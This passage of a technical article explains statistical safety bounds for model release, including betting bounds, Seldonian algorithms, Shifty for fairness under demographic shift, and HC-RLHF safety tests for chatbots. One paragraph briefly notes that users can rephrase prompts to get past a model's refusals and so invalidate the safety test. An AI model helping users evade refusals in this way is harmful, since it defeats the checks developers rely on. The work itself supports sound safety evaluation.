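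The method has two limitations. The binomial calculation requires a yes-or-no outcome, so the method can't directly handle a quantity such as the size of a prediction error. And the number of survivors depends on the largest weight, even if very few cases have it.

### Bounds from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take a different route. To test whether the deployment rate could be some value m, they imagine a gambler who bets that the true rate is lower than m. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each test case multiplies that wealth by 1 + λ(m − X), where λ is the size of the bet. After n cases the wealth is

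K(m) = (1 + λ₁(m − X₁)) × (1 + λ₂(m − X₂)) × … × (1 + λₙ(m − Xₙ)).

Each bet must lie between 0 and 1/(b − m), so that the wealth can't become negative. The gambler may use earlier cases to choose a bet, but must choose it before seeing the case it applies to.

To test m = 5%, the gambler makes a constant bet of 0.078. Each harmless case multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.0039, each harmful case from group A multiplies it by 0.952, and each harmful case from group B multiplies it by 0.692. After 9,850 harmless cases and 150 harmful ones, the wealth is about 130,000. The gambler would have to be very lucky to win this much if the deployment rate were 5%, so the developer can rule out 5%. Against m = 3.0%, the same bets would leave the gambler with about 0.02.

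The threshold for "extraordinarily lucky" comes from Markov's inequality. If m is the true rate, X has mean m, so each multiplier has an expected value of 1 whatever the bet. The expected final wealth is therefore also 1. Since wealth is never negative, the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20, because a higher probability would push the mean above 1. In general, the probability of reaching 1/δ is at most δ.

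The tester therefore rules out every value of m at which the wealth reaches 1/δ, and the probability that this rules out the true rate is at most δ. With a constant bet, the wealth rises with m, so the upper bound is the value of m at which the wealth reaches 20. In the example this is about 3.9%, and the bound is exact.

### How large should the bets be?

For small bets, the logarithm of the final wealth is approximately nλ(m − X̄) − nλ²V/2. The first term is the gain from betting in the right direction, and the second is the cost of fluctuations along the way. Setting the expression equal to ln(1/δ) and solving for m gives a margin of

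ln(1/δ) / nλ + λV / 2.

A larger bet shrinks the first part but increases the second. The margin is smallest at λ = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / nV ), where it equals √( 2V ln(1/δ) / n ), the main term of Bennett's inequality. The method adapts to low variance because, when the observations fluctuate little, the gambler can bet more and needs a smaller gap between m and X̄ to reach 20.

The bet of 0.078 comes from this formula with V = 0.099. The developer cannot calculate V from the full test set and then bet on the same cases, but could use a figure from earlier data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend recalculating the variance as the cases come in, basing each bet only on the cases before it, and capping the bet's size. A badly chosen bet makes the bound looser but never invalid. In the example, a constant bet of 0.02 would give a bound of 4.6%, and a constant bet of 0.2 would give 5.5%.

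Hoeffding's inequality is a version of this game with worse odds. It replaces each multiplier with exp( λ(m − X) − λ²b²/8 ), whose expected value is at most 1. The subtracted term, λ²b²/8, is large enough for the worst possible variance, so when the actual variance is low, it reduces the gambler's wealth more than necessary.

When the bets depend on earlier cases, the result also depends on the order of the test set. A tester can shuffle the cases many times and average the final wealths. This preserves the guarantee because the average still has an expected value of 1, but picking the most favourable order would break it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas report that, in their experience, averaging neither helps nor hurts.

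### Checking the bound as data arrives

Markov's inequality applies only to the wealth after a fixed number of cases. Ville's inequality is stronger, because it limits the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ to the same δ. A developer can therefore recompute a betting bound after every labelled case and stop as soon as it falls below the tolerance.

The other bounds in this section are valid only if the developer fixes the sample size in advance. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) prove a related result in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* about rules that set a predictor's threshold from a growing sample. If the safety margin shrinks faster than √( ln ln n / n ), as fixed-size margins do, the error rate will almost surely exceed its limit at infinitely many sample sizes.

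Hultberg and colleagues also derive a bound for weighted data that holds at any sample size and needs no limit b. Because the average weight under P is 1, the harm rate in deployment equals 1 minus the mean of w(1 − H), the weighted rate of harmless cases. Subtracting a lower bound on that mean from 1 therefore gives an upper bound on the harm rate. As with the policies that Thomas and colleagues evaluated, missing some rare large values can't make the lower bound too high.

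The margin depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 20,000 in the example. If the developer tunes the formula in advance for a sum of that size, the bound is about 6.8%. Much of the looseness comes from counting the squared weights of all 10,000 cases. The other variance-based bounds use the variance of wH instead, and harmless cases add very little to it.

### The choice of bound decides the release

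All of the following numbers come from the same model, the same 10,000 test cases and the same weights, with δ = 0.05.

| Method | Guarantee | Requirements beyond independent cases and known weights | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Exact | Limit b on the weights | 7.9% |
| b × Clopper–Pearson under P | Exact | Limit b, yes-or-no harm | 6.9% |
| Hultberg and colleagues | Exact, at all sample sizes | Harm between 0 and 1 | 6.8% |
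| Empirical Bernstein | Exact | Limit b | 4.2% |
| Betting, constant bet of 0.078 | Exact, at all sample sizes | Limit b, each bet chosen before its case | 3.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then Clopper–Pearson | Exact | Limit b, yes-or-no harm, a single random selection | 3.6% |
| BCa bootstrap | Approximate | Enough heavily weighted harmful cases | 3.6% |
| Student's t | Approximate | Approximately normal sample mean | 3.5% |

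At a tolerance of 5%, the same model fails the release test under the first three methods and passes under the other five. At 4%, it would also fail under the empirical Bernstein bound but still pass under the betting bound.

More data would change some of these decisions. If the rates in the sample stayed the same, Hoeffding's bound would reach 5% at about 60,000 test cases, the empirical Bernstein bound at about 4,600, and the bound from rejection sampling at about 1,400. Hoeffding's bound would therefore be an expensive choice for a developer who pays reviewers to label each case.

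Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, show that part of this ranking holds generally for large samples. With well-chosen bets, the betting interval eventually becomes at least as narrow as the one Bernstein's inequality (a close relative of Bennett's) gives when the variance is known. Maurer and Pontil's interval is wider than Bernstein's, and Hoeffding's is wider still unless the variance is close to its maximum. They also prove that no method valid for every distribution on the range can do much better than betting. The remaining gap is a factor of about two in width, plus a logarithmic term.

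Rejection sampling isn't part of that comparison, because it uses the weights and the yes-or-no outcomes separately. Its advantage in the example depends on which group has the higher harm rate. If the rates were reversed, with 6% in group A and 1% in group B, the weighted rate would be 4.0%. Rejection sampling would still discard five-sixths of group A, which would now account for most of the harm. Its bound would be about 4.7%, compared with 4.5% for betting.

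A tester also has to check whether a formula is one-sided or two-sided. Shekhar and Ramdas give two-sided intervals, which divide δ equally between the two ends and so contain ln(2/δ) where a one-sided Hoeffding bound has ln(1/δ). The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval fails only 2.5% of the time, so it is valid but looser than necessary. With Hoeffding, the upper end would be 8.4% instead of 7.9%. The empirical Bernstein bound above also contains ln(2/δ), but it is already one-sided and uses half of δ to bound the variance. Its two-sided version contains ln(4/δ) and gives 4.3%.

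The developer must choose the method before seeing the results. Each exact bound in the table fails with probability at most 5%, but the lowest of several bounds fails whenever any of them does. To use the lowest of all six exact bounds, the developer would have to compute each with δ/6, which would make them all looser.

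## How does a training algorithm use the bound to release or refuse a model?

In the calculations so far, the developer tested an existing model. A training algorithm can also run this test and return a model only if the bound is within the tolerance. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They released the idea as a preprint in 2017 and published it in *Science* in 2019.

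An ordinary training algorithm searches a set of models for the one that scores best on an objective, such as low prediction error. A user who also wants to prevent some harm can subtract a penalty for it from the objective, but then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in harm. The user can instead restrict the search to acceptable models, but identifying them requires knowledge of the data distribution that users rarely have.

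Thomas and colleagues instead treat the design of the algorithm as the thing to optimise:

choose the algorithm a that maximises f(a), subject to Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

Here f measures how useful the algorithm is, and each gᵢ is, as before, a safety quantity minus its tolerance. A user can set several of these limits, each with its own failure probability. Because the constraint applies to the algorithm and not to any single model, the algorithm's designer must ensure it holds before a user supplies any data. The user then chooses g and δ, and needs only a way to score individual outcomes. Someone who can recognise a harmful output can score it 1 and every other output 0, without knowing how often any model produces one. The framework doesn't protect against harms that the user didn't think of.

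### Splitting the data

Most Seldonian algorithms divide the data at random into two parts. They use one part to train a *candidate model* and the other to run the *safety test*, which computes a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's safety quantity. If the bound is within the tolerance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns *no solution found*. In the running example, the 10,000 held-out cases are the safety part. The rejection-sampling bound is 3.6%, so with a tolerance of 5% the algorithm would return the model.

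The proof of the guarantee uses the fact that the bound is too low with probability at most δ. It doesn't depend on how the developer trained the candidate. A careless or even malicious training procedure would lead to more refusals, but the chance of releasing an unacceptable model would still be at most δ.

However, δ does not limit the share of released models that are unacceptable. Suppose a training procedure only produces models with harm rates just above the tolerance. In 1,000 independent runs with δ = 0.05, up to about 50 models would pass the test by luck, and all of them would be unacceptable. The guarantee would still hold, because at least about 950 runs would release nothing.

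Splitting also takes data away from training. If the developer set aside only 1,400 cases for the safety test, the model in the example, whose true rate is 3.0%, would have roughly an even chance of passing at a 5% tolerance. With 4,000 cases, the chance would be over 90%. More safety cases than that would help this model very little, and the developer could use them better for training.

### Why the same data cannot do both jobs

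Suppose the developer adds a filter that blocks the exact prompts behind the 150 harmful outputs in the test set. The harm rate on that test set is now zero, whatever the weights. Rejection sampling would leave about 2,500 cases, none of them harmful, and the Clopper–Pearson bound would be 0.12%. But new users will send different prompts, so the harm rate in deployment will still be about 3.0%. If the tolerance is 1%, the developer would release the model even though its harm rate is about three times the limit.

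Training can have the same effect without memorising anything. Suppose an algorithm compares 20 models whose true harm rates are all just above the tolerance and whose errors are unrelated. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If any model passes, an algorithm that selects the lowest bound will select one that does.

The bounds in the previous section hold for a model that the developer fixed before drawing the data. If the developer also uses those data for training, the model depends on them, and their average outcome is no longer an unbiased estimate of the model's harm rate. Using separate data for the safety test avoids this problem because the model is already fixed when the test begins. A developer who adjusts the model after a refusal and retests it on the same safety data loses this separation.

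### Why the algorithm must be able to refuse

An algorithm that always returns a model can't meet the safety guarantee in general. If every model it can train is unacceptable, it will return an unacceptable one. Even if a good model exists, there may be too few cases to tell it from a bad one. The framework therefore allows the output "no solution found".

Whether refusing a model is safe depends on what happens after the refusal. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues simulated the treatment of a person with type 1 diabetes, where a policy determines how much insulin the person injects before a meal. They measured safety by how much a new policy increased hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, compared with the current policy. When the algorithm refuses, the patient keeps the current policy, so the increase is zero.

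In 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased hypoglycaemia, even though its objective included a penalty for it. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the current policy with three to six months of data. Zero failures in 200 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence, so this is fairly strong evidence within the simulator. But safety is measured relative to the current policy, so if that policy already caused frequent hypoglycaemia, a new policy that caused just as much would pass.

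In other settings, there may be no current policy to keep. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic model still has to diagnose its patients some other way, which may be worse than using the model.

An algorithm that always refuses also satisfies the guarantee perfectly. A failure rate therefore means little without the refusal rate beside it.

### Shifty

The safety test described so far protects the user only if deployment resembles the data. Giguere and colleagues extended it to demographic shift with a family of algorithms called *Shifty*. If the user knows the deployment shares, the procedure is as follows:

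1. The user supplies the labelled data, the safety quantity with its tolerance, δ, and the deployment share q(t) of each group.
2. The algorithm divides the data into a training part and a safety part.
3. It uses the training part to search for a candidate model.
4. It runs the candidate on the safety part, multiplies each outcome by the weight φ(t) of its group, and computes a high-confidence upper bound on the weighted mean.
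5. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the tolerance, and "no solution found" otherwise.

The weight φ(t) equals q(t)/p(t) when the safety quantity covers all cases, and it is the corrected ratio when the quantity is a rate among only some of them. The guarantee for deployment comes entirely from line 4. Without the weights, lines 4 and 5 would be an ordinary Seldonian safety test for the training distribution.

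Line 3 determines how often the algorithm has anything to release. A search that looked only at accuracy would often find a model that fails the test. Seldonian algorithms therefore use a training loss that predicts the result. For each model θ that the search considers, they compute a predicted bound Û(θ) from the training part, and then a loss of this form:

L(θ) = prediction loss of θ, if Û(θ) is within the tolerance

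L(θ) = L_max + Û(θ) − tolerance, otherwise

L_max is at least as large as any possible prediction loss, so the search ranks every model it predicts will pass above every model it predicts will fail. Among the models it predicts will fail, it ranks those closest to passing highest, which guides it towards acceptable models.

The algorithm has to use the size of the safety part to predict the bound, because that size will set the margin in the real test. In the running example, the weighted mean is 3.0%, and the t bound is about 4.6% with 1,000 safety cases and about 5.3% with 500. The same model is therefore a reasonable candidate with 1,000 cases but a likely refusal with 500. With 500 cases, the search should favor a model with a lower harm rate, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

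The predicted bound must also use the deployment weights. Another model might cause harm in 0.5% of cases in group A and 12% in group B. Under P its harm rate is 1.65%, close to the first model's 1.5%, so a small gain in accuracy could make it look like the better choice. Under Q its rate is 5.1%, above the tolerance. An algorithm that used the weights only in the safety test could devote all its training to a model like this and then refuse to release it.

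Because the search evaluates many models on the same training part, its predictions tend to be too optimistic. A designer can compensate by widening the predicted margin. Doubling it would raise the prediction for 1,000 safety cases from 4.6% to 6.3%, so the search would move on to a safer model. If the designer gets this adjustment wrong, the algorithm will refuse more often or give up more accuracy than necessary, but the guarantee will still hold.

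The jump in the loss is awkward for the gradient-based methods that developers normally use to train neural networks. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, who replicated the experiments, point out that the original code uses only CMA-ES. This method draws a population of candidate parameter settings, computes the loss of each, and draws the next population closer to the best ones. It needs no gradients, but it takes more time, computing power and data than gradient-based methods. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues therefore question whether Shifty can in practice train every kind of model that it can in theory.

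### Safety quantities made of several rates

Many definitions of fairness combine several averages. *Disparate impact*, for example, compares the rates at which a classifier selects people from two groups. A common version requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other's. As a safety quantity, this is

g = 0.8 − min( r_w / r_m, r_m / r_w ),

where r_w and r_m are the selection rates for women and men. The bounds from the previous section apply to means of independent observations. They don't apply directly to a ratio of two means, because no single case gives an unbiased estimate of the ratio.

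For such definitions, Shifty first uses the deployment weights to compute a confidence interval for each rate, dividing δ among the intervals. It then uses *interval arithmetic* to find the range of values g could take if every rate were in its interval.

Suppose a hiring model selects 27% of women and 30% of men after reweighting. With δ = 0.05, each interval may fail with probability 0.025. Let the intervals be 25% to 29% for women and 28.5% to 31.5% for men. The lowest possible ratio is the lowest rate for women divided by the highest rate for men, or 25 / 31.5 = 0.794. The upper bound on g is therefore 0.8 − 0.794 = 0.006, which is above zero, so the algorithm refuses the model.

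The combined range contains the true g whenever both intervals contain the true rates. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one interval fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing, here 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05. The combined range therefore contains the true g with probability at least 0.95. The intervals don't have to be independent, so they can come from the same cases.

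This generality makes the bound looser. The estimated ratio is 0.90, well above 0.8, but the calculation assumes that the women's rate is at the bottom of its interval and the men's rate is at the top, and both errors rarely happen together. If the intervals come from a normal approximation, a one-sided bound computed directly for the ratio would be about 0.84, and the model would pass. But someone would have to derive the formula for that bound, whereas interval arithmetic lets users write their own definitions from sums, differences, ratios and maxima of averages without deriving anything.

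Adding more rates widens each interval relatively little. A limit on the gaps in both false-positive and false-negative rates between women and men involves four rates, so each interval may fail with probability 0.0125. Under the normal approximation, the margin for each rate rises from 2.24 standard errors to 2.50. The intervals usually widen more because each rate is estimated from only a fraction of the cases.

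### Testing Shifty with a known shift

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on two datasets. UCI Adult contains census records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other contains the Brazilian university records that Thomas and colleagues had used to predict grades. In the known-shift experiments, they gave Shifty the group frequencies in deployment, which differed from those in training. They set δ to 0.05, ran 25 trials in each setting, and compared Shifty with existing methods for training fair models. They report that Shifty's models avoided bias after the shift, unlike those of the existing methods.

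Twenty-five trials are enough to reveal a method that fails badly, but too few to confirm a failure rate below 5%. If a baseline failed in all 25, its true failure rate would be at least 89%, at 95% confidence. An algorithm with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 11%, and one with a single failure could have a rate of up to about 18%. Confirming a rate below 5% would take at least 59 trials without a failure. The main reason to believe that Shifty keeps its failure rate within δ is therefore the proof, which holds only if its conditions are met. The trials mainly show that a shift can invalidate other methods' guarantees and that Shifty can still find models to release.

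The replication used the original code with small adjustments and took 80 hours of computing. Its results were close to the original results, and Buchner and colleagues concluded that they supported the claim that Shifty reliably guarantees fairness under demographic shift. But the team could not confirm that Shifty does this without losing accuracy when it has enough training data.

Shifty and the baselines used different classifiers and optimisation methods, so a difference in accuracy could come from the optimiser rather than the fairness guarantee. The guarantee could also reduce accuracy even when the measured accuracies are equal. The original paper gives its results only as plots, which makes exact comparison hard, so Buchner and colleagues published their raw numbers.

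Shifty may lose some accuracy because it trains on only part of the data and its candidates have to stay far enough inside the tolerance to leave room for the margin. Both effects shrink as the dataset grows. The fairness constraint remains, so if the most accurate model is unfair, an algorithm that refuses unfair models can only release a less accurate one.

The replication is also a weaker check on the software than on the results. Buchner and colleagues found the code complex and poorly documented, and some of its settings differed from those in the paper. They had trouble verifying that each part worked. An error in the original code could have affected both sets of results. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) published another study in the same journal, *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*. The title adds a negation sign to the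 journal's usual label for replications, which suggests that this attempt was less successful.

### The same test for a language model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied the Seldonian design to chatbots in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

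A single reward can mix up helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, separates them by training a *cost model* on people's judgements of which answer is more harmful. It then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. But it enforces this limit only approximately during training and gives no guarantee about the finished model. The new method, HC-RLHF, adds a safety test on held-out prompts. Its safety condition is

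g = E[ C(x, y) ] − τ ≤ 0,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, C is the cost and τ is the tolerance. The candidate answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the test computes a Student's t bound on the average. (The algorithm as printed in the paper compares the bound on the average cost with zero, which is correct only for τ = 0. For other tolerances the developer has to subtract τ first.)

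During training, HC-RLHF uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the same condition. It requires the average cost plus K standard deviations to be at most τ, with

K = 4t_B / √B + 2t_s / √nₛ.

B is the number of prompts in a training batch, nₛ is the number in the safety part, and t_B and t_s are the corresponding quantiles of Student's t distribution. The researchers found that the factors 4 and 2 balance safety and helpfulness well. With batches of 64, 4,000 safety prompts and δ = 0.1, K would be about 0.69. The safety test would add a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that satisfies the training condition would usually pass the test easily.

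The standard deviation in this condition also changes what the model learns by adding a training penalty that grows with the squared distance between an answer's cost and the average cost. Training therefore discourages unusually harmful answers, even if many harmless ones would balance them in the average.

### How well does HC-RLHF work?

To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, 30 times on resampled datasets of 1,000 prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 models was unsafe on a large held-out dataset. If the 30 trials were independent, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%, but the resampled datasets overlap. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that training produced safe candidates, but not whether the test would have stopped an unsafe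 one.

Another experiment used Llama 3.2-3B, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. The tolerances were 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, where a lower number is stricter. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at every tolerance, while Safe RLHF produced unsafe ones at −9 and −12. There was only one trial at each tolerance, so these results are little evidence of how often either method fails.

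The extra caution did not seem to make the model less helpful. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts, it found HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30, with 15 ties. It found HC-RLHF's answer more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. The evidence for a difference in harmlessness is weaker, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the two models were equally harmless.

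The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, which is not the same as a harm rate. A few very harmful answers can coexist with a low average. In addition, the cost model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, using the probability

Pr( answer 1 is more harmful than answer 2 ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( C₂ − C₁ ) ).

Adding the same constant to both costs leaves this probability unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine which cost value separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower the costs of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. A developer would therefore need to use human labels to check what a cost of zero means before using a tolerance of zero.

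### What reweighting would add

The HC-RLHF guarantee holds only if the prompts in deployment have the same distribution as those in the safety part. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption and note that it can fail if harmful prompts that were rare in training become more common, or if users rephrase their requests to evade detection.

Reweighting could handle a change in how often each type of prompt appears. Suppose the average cost of the model's answers is −5 for ordinary prompts and +3 for risky ones. If 10% of prompts are risky, the overall average is −4.2. At 40% it is −1.8, which still satisfies a tolerance of zero. At 70% it is +0.6, and the model is unsafe. A developer who knew the share of each prompt type in deployment could multiply each cost in the safety test by q(t)/p(t), where t is the type of prompt, and compute the bound from the weighted costs. The training condition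 would need the same weights, for the same reason as in Shifty.

For language models, part of the stable-conditionals assumption holds automatically. The candidate generates the answers in the safety test, and a fixed cost model scores them. The distribution of costs for any given prompt will therefore be the same in deployment, as long as the developer doesn't change the model, its system prompt or its sampling settings. But nobody can directly measure how common each prompt is, so the developer would have to group prompts into types and assume that the mix within each type stays the same.

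Users can break this assumption by rephrasing their prompts. If they learn which wording gets past the model's refusals, risky prompts could have a higher average cost in deployment than in the safety part, even if their share of all prompts doesn't change. All the weights would then equal 1, so the weighted bound would equal the unweighted one. To detect the higher cost, the developer would need to collect some of the new prompts and run the model on them.

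## What if the weights are not known exactly?

So far the developer has known that group B will make up exactly 40% of deployment. A real forecast is more likely to be a range, such as 20% to 50%. Sometimes there is no forecast, and the developer has to estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment cases. A bound calculated without accounting for this uncertainty can fail with probability far above δ.

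### A range for each group's share

The user can give Shifty a lower and an upper limit for each group's share instead of exact shares. Shifty then uses the largest upper bound over all the mixes that those limits permit. If U(D, q) is the bound computed from the data D with the weights for mix q, and 𝒬 is the set of permitted mixes, the worst-case bound is

U_max(D) = max U(D, q) over all q in 𝒬.

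Because the algorithm takes the highest bound over 𝒬, it doesn't have to divide δ among the mixes, even though 𝒬 usually contains infinitely many. The developer who wanted to use the lowest of six bounds did have to divide it. Let q* be the actual deployment mix and s(q*) the harm rate there. Since q* is in 𝒬, U_max(D) is at least U(D, q*). U_max(D) can therefore fall below s(q*) only if U(D, q*) does too, and that happens with probability at most δ.

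The argument relies only on the bound for the actual mix, even though nobody knows which bound that is. It requires that the range contain the actual mix and that the user set the range without looking at D.

The following table shows the cost of a wider range for the running example, using Student's t bound with δ = 0.05.

| Permitted share of group B | Harm rate at the upper limit | Worst-case t bound |
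|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 20% to 50% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 20% to 60% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 20% to 80% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 0% to 100% | 6.0% | 7.3% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the model passes for the first three ranges. The upper limit of the range can be as high as about 63% with 10,000 test cases and about 74% with 100,000. It can't reach 80%, however much data the developer collects, because the harm rate there is exactly 5.0% and a valid bound must be at or above that rate in at least 95% of samples.

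### Finding the worst mix

For a single harm rate, the maximum is easy to find. The weighted mean is linear in the group shares and its standard error is convex, so the t bound is convex. A convex function takes its largest value at a corner of the permitted region, where every share but one is at one of its limits. With two groups there are only two corners, and in the example the bounds there are 2.3% (when group B's share is 20%) and 4.1% (when it is 50%). Ten groups have at most 5,120 corners, which a computer can check quickly.

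Fairness definitions that combine several rates don't generally have this shape, so the worst mix may be somewhere inside the region. Shifty then has to search for it with a numerical optimiser. The worst mix is the one that gives the highest value, so if the optimiser misses that value, the resulting bound is too low.

The guarantee can fail if the search over q misses the maximum of U(D, q), even if the formula for U(D, q) is exact. Suppose the permitted range is 20% to 50%, but the optimiser stops at 40% and returns a bound of about 3.5%. If the actual share is 50%, the harm rate is also 3.5%, and the bound fails in nearly half of all samples. The developer needs a method that provably finds the maximum, or a margin that covers the most the search could have missed it by.

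Giguere and colleagues also tested Shifty with ranges instead of exact shares, on the same census and university data. They report that its models again avoided bias under demographic shift, unlike those of existing methods.

The result of such a test depends on which mix the experimenter uses for deployment. In the running example, a bound computed for the range 20% to 50% would fail in fewer than 1% of samples if the actual share were 40%. A low failure rate at 40% is therefore weak evidence that the bound is valid at 50%, where it is allowed to fail in up to 5% of samples.

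The range can also come from data. Suppose the developer records the group, but not the outcome, of 10,000 cases drawn from the deployment distribution, and 4,000 of them belong to group B. The developer can use half of δ for a confidence interval on group B's share and the other half for the bound on harm. The interval runs from 38.9% to 41.1%, and the worst-case t bound is then about 3.7%, compared with 3.5% for a share of exactly 40%. By the union bound, the chance that either step fails is at most 5%.

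### Estimating weights with a classifier

Counting works for groups because many cases share the same group. It doesn't work directly for the covariate-shift weight q(x)/p(x) when the input x is an image or text, since the same input rarely appears twice. The tester has to estimate the ratio from similarities between inputs.

A common method turns this into a classification problem. The tester pools equal numbers of unlabelled cases from P and Q, and trains a classifier to predict which distribution each case came from. Let g(x) be the probability that x came from P. For a perfect classifier,

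g(x) = p(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) ), so 1 / g(x) − 1 = q(x) / p(x).

In the running example, group B makes up 10% of P and 40% of Q, so a group B case in the pool came from P with probability 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The formula gives a weight of 1 / 0.2 − 1 = 4. For group A, the probability is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, and the weight is 0.667.

Small errors in the classifier can cause large errors in the weights. If it gives 0.25 instead of 0.2 for group B, the weight falls from 4 to 3. The problem is worst for cases that are much more common under Q than under P. If the classifier gives 0.02 when g(x) should be 0.01, the weight falls from 99 to 49.

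Testers often use logistic regression as the classifier. Adil and Błasiok (2025) note in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* that nobody had proved how accurate the final deployment average would be with this method. They prove a guarantee for the case where P and Q belong to the same *exponential family*, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, binomial and Poisson families. The logarithm of the density ratio is then a linear function of certain features of x, which is the form that logistic regression fits.

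The guarantee requires a number of samples proportional to B⁴D / ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error in the average, D is the number of features and B measures how far apart P and Q are. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the required sample by 256, compared with four if the ratio were already known and bounded. The B⁴D / ε⁸ figure is an upper limit, so the method may need far fewer samples in practice, but a developer who wants to rely on the proof needs the full number.

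Adil and Błasiok also show that estimating the two densities separately and then dividing one by the other can work. This is commonly considered a bad idea because a small error in p(x) causes a large error in the ratio wherever p(x) is small. The approach works if the estimate of Q is within ε of the truth and the estimate of P is within ε/B, where B is now a limit that the ratio rarely comes close to. Both distances are in *total variation*, which adds up the differences between two densities. Their method discards cases whose estimated ratio is above B.

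### Fitting the ratio by least squares

A tester can also fit the weights directly, without a classifier. The aim is to find a function ŵ that minimises the average squared error E_P[(ŵ − w)²]. This seems to require the true weights w, but expanding the square gives

E_P[(ŵ − w)²] = E_P[ŵ²] − 2E_P[wŵ] + E_P[w²].

If the weights w are not known exactly, the tester can look for an estimate ŵ that minimises the mean squared error E_P[(ŵ − w)²], which expands to E_P[ŵ²] − 2E_P[wŵ] + E_P[w²]. The last term doesn't depend on ŵ, and E_P[wŵ] equals E_Q[ŵ] by the change-of-measure identity. The tester can therefore minimise E_P[ŵ²] − 2E_Q[ŵ], and can estimate both averages from unlabelled cases.

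In the running example, let a be the weight for group A and b the weight for group B. The quantity to minimise is 0.9a² + 0.1b² − 2(0.6a + 0.4b). Its minimum is at a = 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.667 and b = 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, which are the correct weights.

This method also assumes that the ratio has a particular form. Park and colleagues mention a guarantee that Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama proved in 2009, which holds when the true ratio is a linear combination of *kernels*, functions that measure how similar an input is to certain reference points. If the true ratio has a different form, the fit converges to the closest function of the assumed form, and some error remains however many cases the tester collects.

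### How an error in the weights biases the bound

If the tester uses estimated weights ŵ instead of the true weights w, the weighted mean has the bias

E_P[ŵH] − s(Q) = E_P[ (ŵ − w)H ].

H is zero for harmless cases, so only errors in the weights of harmful cases affect the estimated harm rate. Underestimating those weights makes the estimate too low, and overestimating them makes it too high.

Suppose the classifier gives group B a weight of 3, and group A a weight of 0.778 so that the average weight is still 1. The estimated harm rate is then 2.5%, as if group B made up 30% of deployment. The t bound from 10,000 cases is about 2.9%, below the true rate of 3.0%, and it would fail in about two-thirds of samples. More labelled cases would make it fail more often, because the bound would approach 2.5%.

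Errors in the other direction make a bound too loose to be useful. Park and colleagues simulated two Gaussian distributions over 2,048-dimensional inputs and set a 1% limit on how often a prediction set could miss the true label. Rejection sampling met the limit with both the true weights and a classifier's weights, but the classifier's weights made the prediction sets far larger than necessary, so the miss rate was close to zero. This is probably because a single greatly overestimated weight raises b, and rejection sampling then keeps very few cases.

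Shifty uses some estimated weights even when the deployment shares are known. If a rate covers only some of the cases, the corrected weight φ(t) contains the frequencies Pr_P(ξ | t) and Pr_P(t | ξ). The developer estimates these from the labelled data, but the proof treats φ(t) as known.

Error in the weights makes little difference in the earlier example of a filter that blocks harmless requests. The share of group B requests that are harmless is 40%, estimated from 1,000 cases, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. An error of that size would change the estimated false-positive rate in deployment by about 0.11 points. The standard error from the filter's mistakes is already about 0.54 points, and including the error in the weights would raise it by only about 2%. But if the event ξ is rare in an important group, the extra error can be much larger. A developer who wants an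 exact guarantee can use part of δ to put confidence intervals around the frequency of ξ in each group.

### Weight intervals under covariate shift

Park and colleagues replace each estimated weight with an interval that contains the true weight with high probability. They build the intervals in three steps.

1. They train a classifier to separate unlabelled cases from P and Q, and use its output to give each input a rough weight.
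2. They sort inputs with similar rough weights into K bins.
3. They take fresh cases from P and Q, count how many fall into each bin, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin's share under each distribution.

Let bin j have a share between p_low and p_high under P, and between q_low and q_high under Q. The weight of any input in the bin then lies between

(q_low − E) / (p_high + E) and (q_high + E) / (p_low − E).

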